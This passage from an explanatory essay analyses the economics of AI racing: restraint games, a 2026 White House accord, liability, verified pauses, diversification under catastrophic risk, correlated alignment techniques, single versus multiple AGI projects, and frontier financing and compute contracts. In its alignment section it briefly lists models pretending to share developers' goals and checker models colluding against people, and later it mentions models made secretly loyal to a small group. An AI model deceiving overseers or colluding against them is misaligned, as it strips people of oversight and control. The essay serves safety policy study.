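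Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than restraint by all three. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. If the prize is less than three times what each company is worth without it, a small act of restraint by one developer makes the other two speed up. Gan's result is consistent with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues only for large prizes or large acts of restraint, so a developer can't count on its rivals to follow its pledge.

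### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to set up four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the pace of AI development.

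Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, since each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. It might make the race safer. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The drop would be larger, but developers would respond to the lower danger by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 percent to the full 75 percent that remains. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

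This treats the accord only as more safety research. An auditor who could hold back a dangerous model would act as a stage gate, which Gan's model doesn't include. Auditors might also provide prompt, credible news that a rival has stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms lack. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so competitors may have no news to respond to.

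### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also cause too much waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy in the first of two periods or wait and run a beta test. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. The test is less conclusive. The firm that deploys first gets a larger market share.

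Because AI systems are built in similar ways, a firm can learn about its own system from a rival's experience. Suppose two firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the rival is about to deploy. If the firm also deploys, it faces an expected liability of 30 in the first period. If it waits, it loses market share worth 20 but learns whether its system is safe without facing that liability, so it should wait. But the rival can reason the same way, and then neither deploys, even if both would be better off learning sooner. If the lost market share were worth 40, both would deploy right away.

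Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to rush when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low, and that each tends to wait for the other to experiment when the chance is higher. When it is higher still, neither firm deploys in the first period, which is also what the two would choose if they acted together. A rush is more likely when going first brings a larger advantage. It is also more likely when the systems are more similar, because the lead is worth most when both turn out to be safe and compete for the same customers. Some cases have two equilibria, and a firm rushes only because it expects the other to.

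Like other ways of learning from use, letting a rival go first makes sense only for harms that end when the rival withdraws its product, because an irreversible catastrophe would also harm the cautious firm.

### Paying for the risk or sharing the prize

Tan's first remedy is a private penalty, which falls only on the developer that deploys and so does not cancel out. Because nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, developers would post a deposit in advance and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the invented case, the advantage of leading over following is 70, so losing a deposit above 70 would remove that advantage. (In Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only when the system proves unsafe, although in his text the developer loses it in every case. Under the formula, the deposit must exceed 175.) To hold both developers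 back until the prize justified the combined harm to them, the deposit would have to be 2,000, twice the shared loss.

Tan acknowledges that no company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The smaller figures are more encouraging because they depend on the prize and the cost, not on the size of the catastrophe. But they apply only if the penalty covers every developer. If it covers only one, that developer withdraws and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

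Choi and colleagues give a more modest rule for harms that a firm could pay for. A firm that receives a quarter of the benefit from its product should bear a quarter of the harm. If a safe system earns the firm 100 and gives customers another 300, and an unsafe one causes 1,000 in damage, the firm's liability should be 250. The firm then weighs benefits and harms in the same proportion as society does. This rule aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but each may still rush to beat the other. Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating deployment directly where a government can't reduce the advantage of going first.

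Liability also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* argues that fierce competition already makes developers invest in preventing many ordinary accidents, because a safer product is often a better one. Research into rare catastrophes brings no such advantage, and the article cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Limited liability adds to the problem, since any penalty beyond what the company is worth does nothing more to deter its owners.

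Sharing the prize gives developers less reason to fear losing. In the invented case, leading and following would both be worth −365 if the follower received 29 percent of the prize. For both developers to wait until the prize reached 1,417, the follower's share would have to be 47 percent. The usual proposal is a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute very large profits from AI. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a company or country that had won the decisive advantage Tan describes would be well placed to break it, and a rival that expects this will race anyway. The clause is more credible if the winner gains only a commercial lead and is still subject to courts and governments.

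Gan's remedies are a common limit on research and complete openness. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry and increase the danger it poses. All of them would then choose the same pace as under a common limit. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals would read the results too. Competitors that agree to a common limit may break antitrust law. The limit would also need effective checks, since a developer that cheats while the others comply gains a lead.

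### Checking that a rival has stopped

Tan expects reliable inspection to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a developer that knows its rival is years away can spend longer on safety. Near the end, inspection may increase that pressure, because a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore wants prize-sharing alongside inspection.

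*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a verified pause between two countries could last. The follower starts six months behind the leader and learns partly by copying it. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. The leader has that long to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

During the pause, both countries' compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can make the same progress in less time. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months.

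| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these. Limiting the growth of compute, which drives the clock, would slow it, but would require inspecting chip purchases as well as training runs. A closer race speeds the clock up. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The dates depend on the values Gan assigns to each country's gains and losses. Even when a pause is worth keeping, racing remains an equilibrium, so two countries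 that distrust each other may never begin a pause.

If the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader safer can make the world less safe. Gan finds this for a ceiling on monthly risk and for the nine-month lag before developers may use a new model in research. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the models are most capable and the follower can catch up. Compute floors spread the same delay over the whole period, so a government facing a foreign rival has another reason to prefer them.

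## Whether spreading money across projects reduces the risk

A funder who can't tell which AI developer will do best could put some money into each. Investors call this diversification, and it protects them well against ordinary losses. A catastrophe is different because any one of the developers could cause it, and everybody would suffer the whole loss.

### Dividing a stake or adding to it

Harry Markowitz put the case for diversification into mathematics in 1952. He judged a portfolio by its average return and its variance, which measures how widely the return scatters around that average. The variance depends on correlation, the degree to which projects succeed or fail together. If an investor splits a fixed sum equally between n projects, each with variance σ² and with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the whole is

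σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Splitting money equally across ten unrelated, equally risky projects cuts the variance of the return to a tenth of what it would be with one. If each pair of projects has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55 percent, and even a thousand projects would leave it at about 50 percent. Frontier developers buy similar chips, use similar methods and depend on the same demand for AI, so an investor who holds several of them probably gets much less protection than the same number of unrelated projects would give.

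The formula describes a fixed sum divided into smaller amounts. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, warned against applying the same reasoning to a growing number of bets. He had offered some colleagues a coin toss that would pay $200 or cost $100. One of them refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses because the law of large numbers would then work in his favor.

A hundred tosses would almost certainly make money, since the chance of an overall loss is about one in 2,300. But the colleague could lose $10,000 instead of $100, and the standard deviation would rise from $150 to $1,500. If he had divided one bet into a hundred tosses that each paid $2 or cost $1, the expected profit would have stayed at $50, the standard deviation would have fallen to $15, and he could never have lost more than $100. In the same way, an insurance company reduces its risk by dividing each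 ship's risk among more owners, not by insuring more ships.

Samuelson argued that someone who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach should also refuse the series. He would refuse the last toss, which would make the second-to-last toss the final one, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Ross (1999) replied in *Adding Risks* that accepting a series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory even for a person who would refuse each one alone. So the colleague may have been rational, but he was wrong if he thought that more tosses reduced the amount he could lose.

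Financing a new AI project with new money adds another chance of catastrophe. An investor who sells most of her shares in one developer to buy shares in nine others divides her own stake, but all ten developers stay the same size.

### When one project can cause the whole loss

Suppose each of ten projects has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.98^10, or 81.7 percent, which leaves an 18.3 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If they are so alike that either all are safe or none is, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent.

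The table covers intermediate correlations, assuming that all ten projects share the same outcome with probability equal to the correlation and otherwise have independent outcomes.

| Correlation | Variance of an investor's return, compared with one project | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10.1% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% |

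Correlation between projects is bad for the investor but good for everyone else if one unsafe project is enough to destroy everything. The expected number of unsafe projects is 0.2 in every row, but correlation makes them more likely to occur together. That lowers the chance of having at least one, and the others can't add to the damage. For harms that add up, such as thefts of customer data, correlation leaves the expected harm unchanged but makes it far more likely that all ten happen together.

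Spreading money across projects can affect financial risk and catastrophic risk differently, because profits and dangers can have different correlations. Two rivals that train their models in almost the same way may be dangerous under the same conditions, while each profits at the other's expense. Owning both protects an investor well against financial losses, and the second adds little to the chance of catastrophe. If two developers instead both depend on the AI boom for revenue but use different secret methods, owning both does little to reduce financial risk, and the combined chance of catastrophe is close to the sum of their separate chances.

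Choi and colleagues note that most leading language systems are built on a small set of foundation models, large general models that developers adapt for particular uses, and so may inherit the same flaws. They favour limiting this similarity to discourage firms from rushing. Their model leaves out irreversible catastrophe. If two projects each have a 2 percent chance of causing one, the combined risk is 2 percent when they would fail together, but almost 4 percent when they fail independently. The policy would therefore have to slow firms enough to halve each project's risk to keep the combined risk from rising.

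### Whether a smaller project is less dangerous

Those ten projects were each as dangerous as one, but a funder who divides a fixed amount of compute between ten projects makes each of them smaller. Whether this helps depends on how quickly danger grows with size. If a project's cumulative hazard is proportional to its compute raised to the power γ, splitting one unit of compute n ways multiplies the total hazard by

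n × (1/n)^γ = n^(1 − γ)

If hazard rises with the square of compute, splitting a large project's compute equally among ten small projects gives each a hundredth of the original hazard, for a total of a tenth. If hazard rises with the square root of compute, each small project has nearly a third of the original hazard, and the total is 3.2 times the original. The next table starts from a single large project with a cumulative hazard of 0.2, which corresponds to an 18.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

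| How hazard depends on compute | Ten independent small projects | Ten that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Rises in proportion | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Rises with the square root | 46.9% | 6.1% |
| Doesn't depend on it | 86.5% | 18.1% |

Nobody has measured γ. It is high if dangerous abilities appear only in models above a certain size, because ten models below that size could be harmless. It is low if the danger comes mainly from things found in projects of any size, such as a careless employee or a badly configured test. Ten small developers would also each need their own security team, and might be able to afford only weak ones.

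Splitting also changes the benefits. If each project's benefit rises with its compute to the power β, and the projects do different things, splitting the compute equally among n projects multiplies the total benefit by n^(1 − β). Splitting therefore lowers the danger per unit of benefit whenever danger rises faster with size than benefit does. This reasoning doesn't cover ten near-identical chatbots, because customers don't need ten of them.

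Even when small projects are safer, they may not stay small, so splitting a large project mostly delays the risk unless there is a lasting limit on size. In Gan's model, a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, if one project is split into ten equal ones, each reaches the original project's size in about 20 months, and there are then ten full-sized projects instead of one.

### Losses with very heavy tails

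So far the possible loss has been a single known amount. Real disasters vary in size, and for some kinds the largest are so much larger than the rest that the losses have no finite average. The standard example is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(X > x) = (1/x)^α, for x of at least 1

The tail index α measures how fast large losses become rare. When α is 1, the probability of a loss above 10 is 10 percent, above 100 it is 1 percent, and above 1,000 it is 0.1 percent. Each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average, and the ranges never end, so the average is infinite. The average is also infinite when α is below 1.

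Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that diversifying makes such losses worse. The average of several independent infinite-mean Pareto losses is more likely to exceed any given threshold than one of them alone. With α equal to 1, an insurer who bears one whole loss has a 10 percent chance of paying more than 10, while an insurer who bears half of each of two losses has an 11.5 percent chance. Sharing makes payments smaller but more frequent, and with tails this heavy the frequency matters more. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions to independent losses with different distributions.

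For large thresholds, the average of n losses exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds nx, which happens with probability about n × (1/nx)^α. This is n^(1 − α) times the probability for a single loss, so α has the same role here as γ had in splitting compute. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, collect estimates of the tail index α from real losses. The estimates for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks are between 0.6 and 0.7. At those values, dividing a stake over ten independent risks makes a very large loss about two to two and a half times as likely. Estimates for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5, which includes values at which diversification helps. No such estimate exists for AI catastrophes, and as Chen and colleagues say, nobody can be sure that any real data come from an infinite-mean distribution.

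The result reverses for gains. Some studies find tail indices below 1 for the financial returns from new technologies, in which case an investor hoping for one enormous success should hold many projects. Gains and losses from the same AI developers could both have heavy tails, and an investor seeking profit would then have reason to spread money across developers even though concentrating it would reduce the risk of loss.

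Losses cannot be infinite, because people and wealth are limited, so their average is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) contrasts infinite-mean losses with finite-mean ones, for which averaging independent losses makes the result less spread out. But sharing bounded losses can still raise the chance of a large payment. If each loss in the example is capped at 1,000, an insurer who holds half of each of two losses has an 11.5 percent chance of paying more than 10, compared with 10 percent for an insurer who holds one whole loss. Sharing does reduce the chance of paying the full 1,000, from one in a thousand to one in a million.

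Which insurer is better off depends on how much the most extreme losses matter. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, note that someone averse to risk at every level of loss will always diversify when losses are bounded. Limited liability can reverse this. An owner with capital of 10 loses all of it whether losses are 11 or 1,000, so only the frequency of ruin matters to her, and she prefers holding the single loss to diversifying.

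Even if losses are capped, the cap may be too high for spreading money across projects to reduce the risk. Ibragimov and Walden prove that, with two projects and a tail index of 0.85, diversifying raises the one-in-a-hundred loss if the worst possible loss is at least about 2,700 times a single project's one-in-a-hundred loss. They think the multiple needed may be much lower, because their proof uses rough bounds. If the worst case is the loss of all American lives, valued at $3.4 quadrillion, their result applies when a single project's one-in-a-hundred loss is below about $1.3 trillion.

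Sharing risk can benefit each insurer but harm society. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) presents a model in which institutions are less likely to collapse together if they share less risk. Suppose that ten insurers, each with capital of 100, cover ten AI developers. If each insurer covers one developer, an accident that costs 1,500 ruins one insurer. If each covers a tenth of every developer, the same accident costs each insurer 150 and ruins all ten. Sharing does let victims collect 1,000 instead of 100, and an accident costing 800 would ruin nobody. Sharing is worse only for accidents too large for the whole industry to absorb, which are the ones that matter most here.

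All of these results apply to people who bear only a fraction of each loss, but humanity bears the whole loss from every project. For a total catastrophe such as extinction, the calculations with 2 percent and 18.3 percent are therefore a better guide than results about averages.

### Looking for one remedy that works

The effect of spreading money reverses when the projects are attempts to make AI safe. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between weakest-link and best-shot problems. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of sea wall, the island is only as safe as the lowest stretch, which is the weakest link. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters because a single hit is enough. Avoiding a catastrophe across several AI developers is a weakest-link problem, while finding a method that would prevent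 a catastrophe is closer to a best-shot problem.

If five independent research approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is 10 percent. Correlation therefore makes research much less likely to produce a remedy, even though it made the dangerous projects safer as a group.

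Spreading a fixed budget still isn't always right. If an approach's chance of success rises with the square root of its funding, giving one approach all the money raises its chance from 10 to 22 percent, while splitting the money among five gives a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance rises in proportion to funding, the single approach reaches 50 percent, and the funder should concentrate the money on it. The chance might rise this way for an expensive experiment that achieves nothing until it is complete.

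A remedy also has to reach every dangerous project. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting a remedy, all five adopt it only 59 percent of the time. The 41 percent chance of finding a remedy then falls to a 24 percent chance of finding one that all five use. Developers must also be able to tell whether a remedy works. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of working and a further 5 percent chance of only appearing to work, a third of apparent successes are false.

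When a funder can try approaches one at a time, the order matters. Martin Weitzman found the best order in 1979, for a searcher who pays to learn the value of each option and finally uses only the best one. Each option gets a score z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of trying the option and X is its uncertain value. The score is the value of a result already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent about trying this option as well. The rule is to try the option with the highest score first, and to stop once the best result so far is worth more than every remaining score.

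Suppose two approaches each cost 1 to try. One has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100, the other has a 50 percent chance of being worth 60, and both are otherwise worth nothing. Their scores are 90 and 58, so the funder should start with the long shot, even though its expected value is 10 and the other's is 30. If the long shot succeeds, the funder can stop, whereas a funder who succeeded with the safer approach first would still want to try the long shot, because 100 would be a large improvement on 60.

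In this example, starting with the long shot is worth 35.1 on average, only slightly more than the 35.0 from starting with the safer approach. Trying both at once is also worth 35.0 and gives an answer sooner. If each trial takes a year, a chance of about 0.4 percent that the later result will come too late is enough to make trying both at once the best plan. If each trial costs more than 5, the order reverses because the safer approach has the higher score. Weitzman's rule is therefore most useful to a funder with expensive experiments and plenty of time. People who expect advanced AI within a few years should mostly run cheap approaches side by side.

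### Safety approaches that share an assumption

The 41 percent figure depends on the five approaches being independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far this is true of real approaches. They consider defence in depth, which means using several techniques at once so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten cases, the same as a single technique, if they always failed together.

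Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the model so much, that developers don't use it.
- Capability: models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: models that are meant to check one another cooperate against people.
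- Spillover: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work turns out to be nearly as hard as doing it.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the preferred ones | Capability, deception, spillover, evaluation, generalisation |
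| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, spillover, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
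| Scientist AI | Researchers build a system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest techniques share almost every weakness, so using all three gives much less protection than it seems to. They all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they all need someone or something to judge the model's work.

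Suppose that every technique fails 10 percent of the time, and that half of this comes from one shared assumption being false. Adding a second technique lowers the risk that all of them fail from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, but eight more lower it only to 5.0 percent, because they all fail when the shared assumption is false. Adding one unrelated technique to the first two instead would cut the risk to 2.1 percent, even if that technique failed 40 percent of the time. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that funders should often prefer an unreliable method with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing methods.

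Debate and representation engineering fit together well by this standard because, apart from the unresolved question of debate's cost, generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. But their different weaknesses help only if a developer can combine the two techniques, and nobody has shown that developers can build debate into the training of a leading model. Scientist AI has few weaknesses, but a company that adopted it would probably fall behind its rivals. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to develop it.

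Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgments, not measurements. Some entries are also inconsistent. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but in their discussion they write that it may be prone to both. The yes-or-no entries also don't show how likely each condition is, which a funder would need to know to estimate how correlated two techniques' failures are. The broad pattern, that cheap techniques have similar weaknesses, doesn't depend on any one entry.

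### One AGI project or several

Merging projects leaves fewer separate chances of disaster, but whether it lowers the total risk depends again on γ. Three independent projects with a 2 percent risk each have a combined risk of 5.9 percent. Merging them into one project with three times the compute lowers the risk to 3.4 percent if hazard rises with the square root of compute, leaves it unchanged if hazard rises in proportion to compute, and raises it to 16.6 percent if hazard rises with the square. The merged project could avoid the increase by using less compute, but that would weaken the usual argument for merging, which is that the merged project would get ahead faster.

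*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines how a merger would also change people's behavior. One Western project would have no Western rivals to race, although teams inside it might still compete. A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's compute might create a longer lead, which the project could spend on safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had created a single project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

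The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would leave fewer places to steal a model from, and the government would probably help protect them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Forethought thinks the main drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they sell advanced AI to the rest of the world because otherwise their rivals would. A single project tied closely to one government would face neither pressure, so a small group could more easily keep the best models for itself, or secretly make them loyal to its members, and use them to seize control of the country.

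Dictatorship is a second kind of catastrophe, and it becomes less likely as the number of projects grows, while loss of control becomes more likely. Suppose a single project has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI and a 5 percent chance of ending in a dictatorship, while three projects have a combined 5.9 percent chance of losing control and a 1 percent chance of ending in a dictatorship. The total risk is then 6.9 percent with one project and 6.8 percent with three. These figures are invented, but small changes to any of them would reverse the order, and nobody knows the true figures to within a factor of ten.

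Forethought calls the overall question "very unclear" but tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good. It expects a merger to intensify the race with China, and it thinks governments could regulate the race between Western companies without merging them. The conclusion depends heavily on that regulation working. If it fails, three projects under competitive pressure may each be far more dangerous than one project would have been. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores having several governments develop AGI together instead. If that arrangement lasted, including China would remove the rival that a Western merger might provoke, and dividing control would make it harder for any one government to seize power.

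A single developer could build the most capable models while many independent groups worked on safety methods and tested those models. This would limit the number of dangerous attempts without narrowing the search for remedies. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. But it cautions that such rules are easier to abandon than real competition, since a project without rivals can also stop listening to its testers.

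## How frontier AI is financed and what the contracts reward

A developer that stops at a stage gate still has to pay for its chips and staff. Whether it can afford to stop, and whether its owners would want it to, depends on how it raised its money and what it promised in return.

### Paying in instalments

Venture capitalists usually invest in tranches, which are instalments due on a set date or when the company meets a condition. An investor who pays 20% now and the other 80% after a successful trial loses only the 20% if the trial fails.

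Tranches also discipline the company, because it has to return to investors for more money. Federal Express raised money in September 1973 at about $204 a share. It then missed its targets, and a year later investors would pay only 63 cents a share, so the existing owners had to give up far more of the company for each dollar raised. William Sahlman, who studied venture capital contracts in 1990, thought staging was investors' most powerful control. In a 1995 study of 794 companies, Paul Gompers found that investors left less time between funding rounds when a company spent heavily on research and had few assets they could sell if it failed.

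Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege modelled a project that may be incapable of success, run by an entrepreneur who could divert investors' money to other uses. Each instalment of funding that produces nothing makes success look less likely. Investors must also offer the entrepreneur enough reward to make spending the money as promised worthwhile, which makes the project more expensive to fund. They therefore give up sooner than they would if they could trust the entrepreneur. Stopping early in this way may not prevent a catastrophe, because the investors stop when success looks unlikely, and an AI project may become dangerous because it is succeeding.

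Another weakness, which Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha pointed out in 2003, is that a company whose next instalment depends on a short-term target has a reason to make its results look better than they are. The company would have the same incentive if the target were a safety test.

### The conditions in the largest AI deals

In March 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would get $10 billion first and the rest at the end of the year, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by then. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, which capped its investors' profits. OpenAI completed the change in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

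Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use, signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It would pay in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into service. The companies never signed a contract on those terms, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead. SoftBank promised another $30 billion in the same round, and Amazon promised $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on further conditions. The Information had reported shortly before that these might include OpenAI listing on the stock market or achieving AGI.

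Amazon has also paid Anthropic $13 billion since 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. It has an option to invest $20 billion more and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each released when Anthropic reaches a stated level of computing capacity. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. By October, NDTV Profit reported, Google could buy up to $20 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and could take up to $10 billion of that as shares at the price the public paid.

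| Investor and developer | Promised | First payment | Condition for the rest | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and partners, OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $10 billion | New corporate structure by year-end | Condition met, rest paid |
| Nvidia, OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $100 billion | None at signing | Gigawatts in service | $30 billion of shares instead |
| SoftBank, OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion, due in April | Dates in July and October | None announced |
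| Amazon, OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion | Reportedly a listing or AGI | None announced |
| Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $15 billion, besides $13 billion already paid | $5 billion per milestone | Computing capacity | Some older notes exchanged for shares |
| Google, Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $40 billion | $10 billion | Performance targets | $10 billion of shares bought at the listing |

Several of the published conditions reward a developer for growing faster, and none concerns safety, though the companies keep some terms confidential. A developer that delayed a data centre until it had finished testing its last model could lose a $5 billion tranche.

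SoftBank's condition led indirectly to a safety commitment. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its new structure, and they used this leverage to ask for concessions. OpenAI agreed to two safety terms that its investors had not asked for. A safety committee of its non-profit foundation can halt the release of a model, and the new company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

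Anthropic no longer depends on tranches in the same way. In November 2026, it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised a further $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Excluding roughly $2 billion that went to founders who sold shares, Anthropic received almost $118 billion before fees, all at once. Shareholders who lose confidence can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised.

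### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it compute, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through those two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. In return for Amazon's money, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036 and must pay the difference if it spends less.

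This gives Amazon a reason to favour more compute, even compute that does not benefit Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing, according to *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that cites TechCrunch. If Amazon makes a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of cloud sales, then for every dollar Anthropic wastes on Amazon's compute, Amazon loses about 15 cents as a shareholder and gains 30 cents as a supplier. An ordinary venture capitalist would want the developer to stop paying for a doubtful project, but a supplier that also owns shares gains from the spending whenever its profit margin is larger than its share of the company.

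### Compute contracts that outlast the test

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It therefore has to order capacity for future models before it has finished or tested their predecessors. A stage gate is valuable because it lets a developer test first and commit the larger sum afterwards, and booking this early reverses that order.

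By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, substantially all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to an amendment to its registration statement reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Lower published totals, such as $518 billion and $807 billion, come from earlier documents or count different things. Reuters found that about 80 percent of the $518 billion was payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

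Many of the large contracts are hard to leave. Most of the terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the later figure for Google comes from Rijo.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | To 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
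| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | To 2033 | Only after a breach or missed deliveries |

The SpaceXAI contract gives Anthropic a real option to stop buying compute. It began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. It has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic could leave for about $9 billion, the cost of the notice period. The compute is less reliable because the supplier can also leave.

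Flexible compute contracts usually cost more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and says it costs significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts. If the short-term price is higher by a fraction m, renting by the month is the better choice only when the chance of not needing the compute exceeds m/(1 + m). At a premium of 50 percent, that threshold is one in three. A developer that thinks it is unlikely to stop will therefore sign the long contract, which makes stopping more expensive.

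The invented project with a pilot and a test shows how this changes a decision. If the test fails a fifth of safe systems, a developer that counts only its own money expects a net gain of 48 from spending another 90 to continue after a failure. If it had already committed the 90 under a contract with no exit, stopping would save nothing, and the expected gain from overruling the test would nearly triple to 138. If the developer could rent out the unused compute for 60, that gain would fall to 78.

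### What a pause would cost

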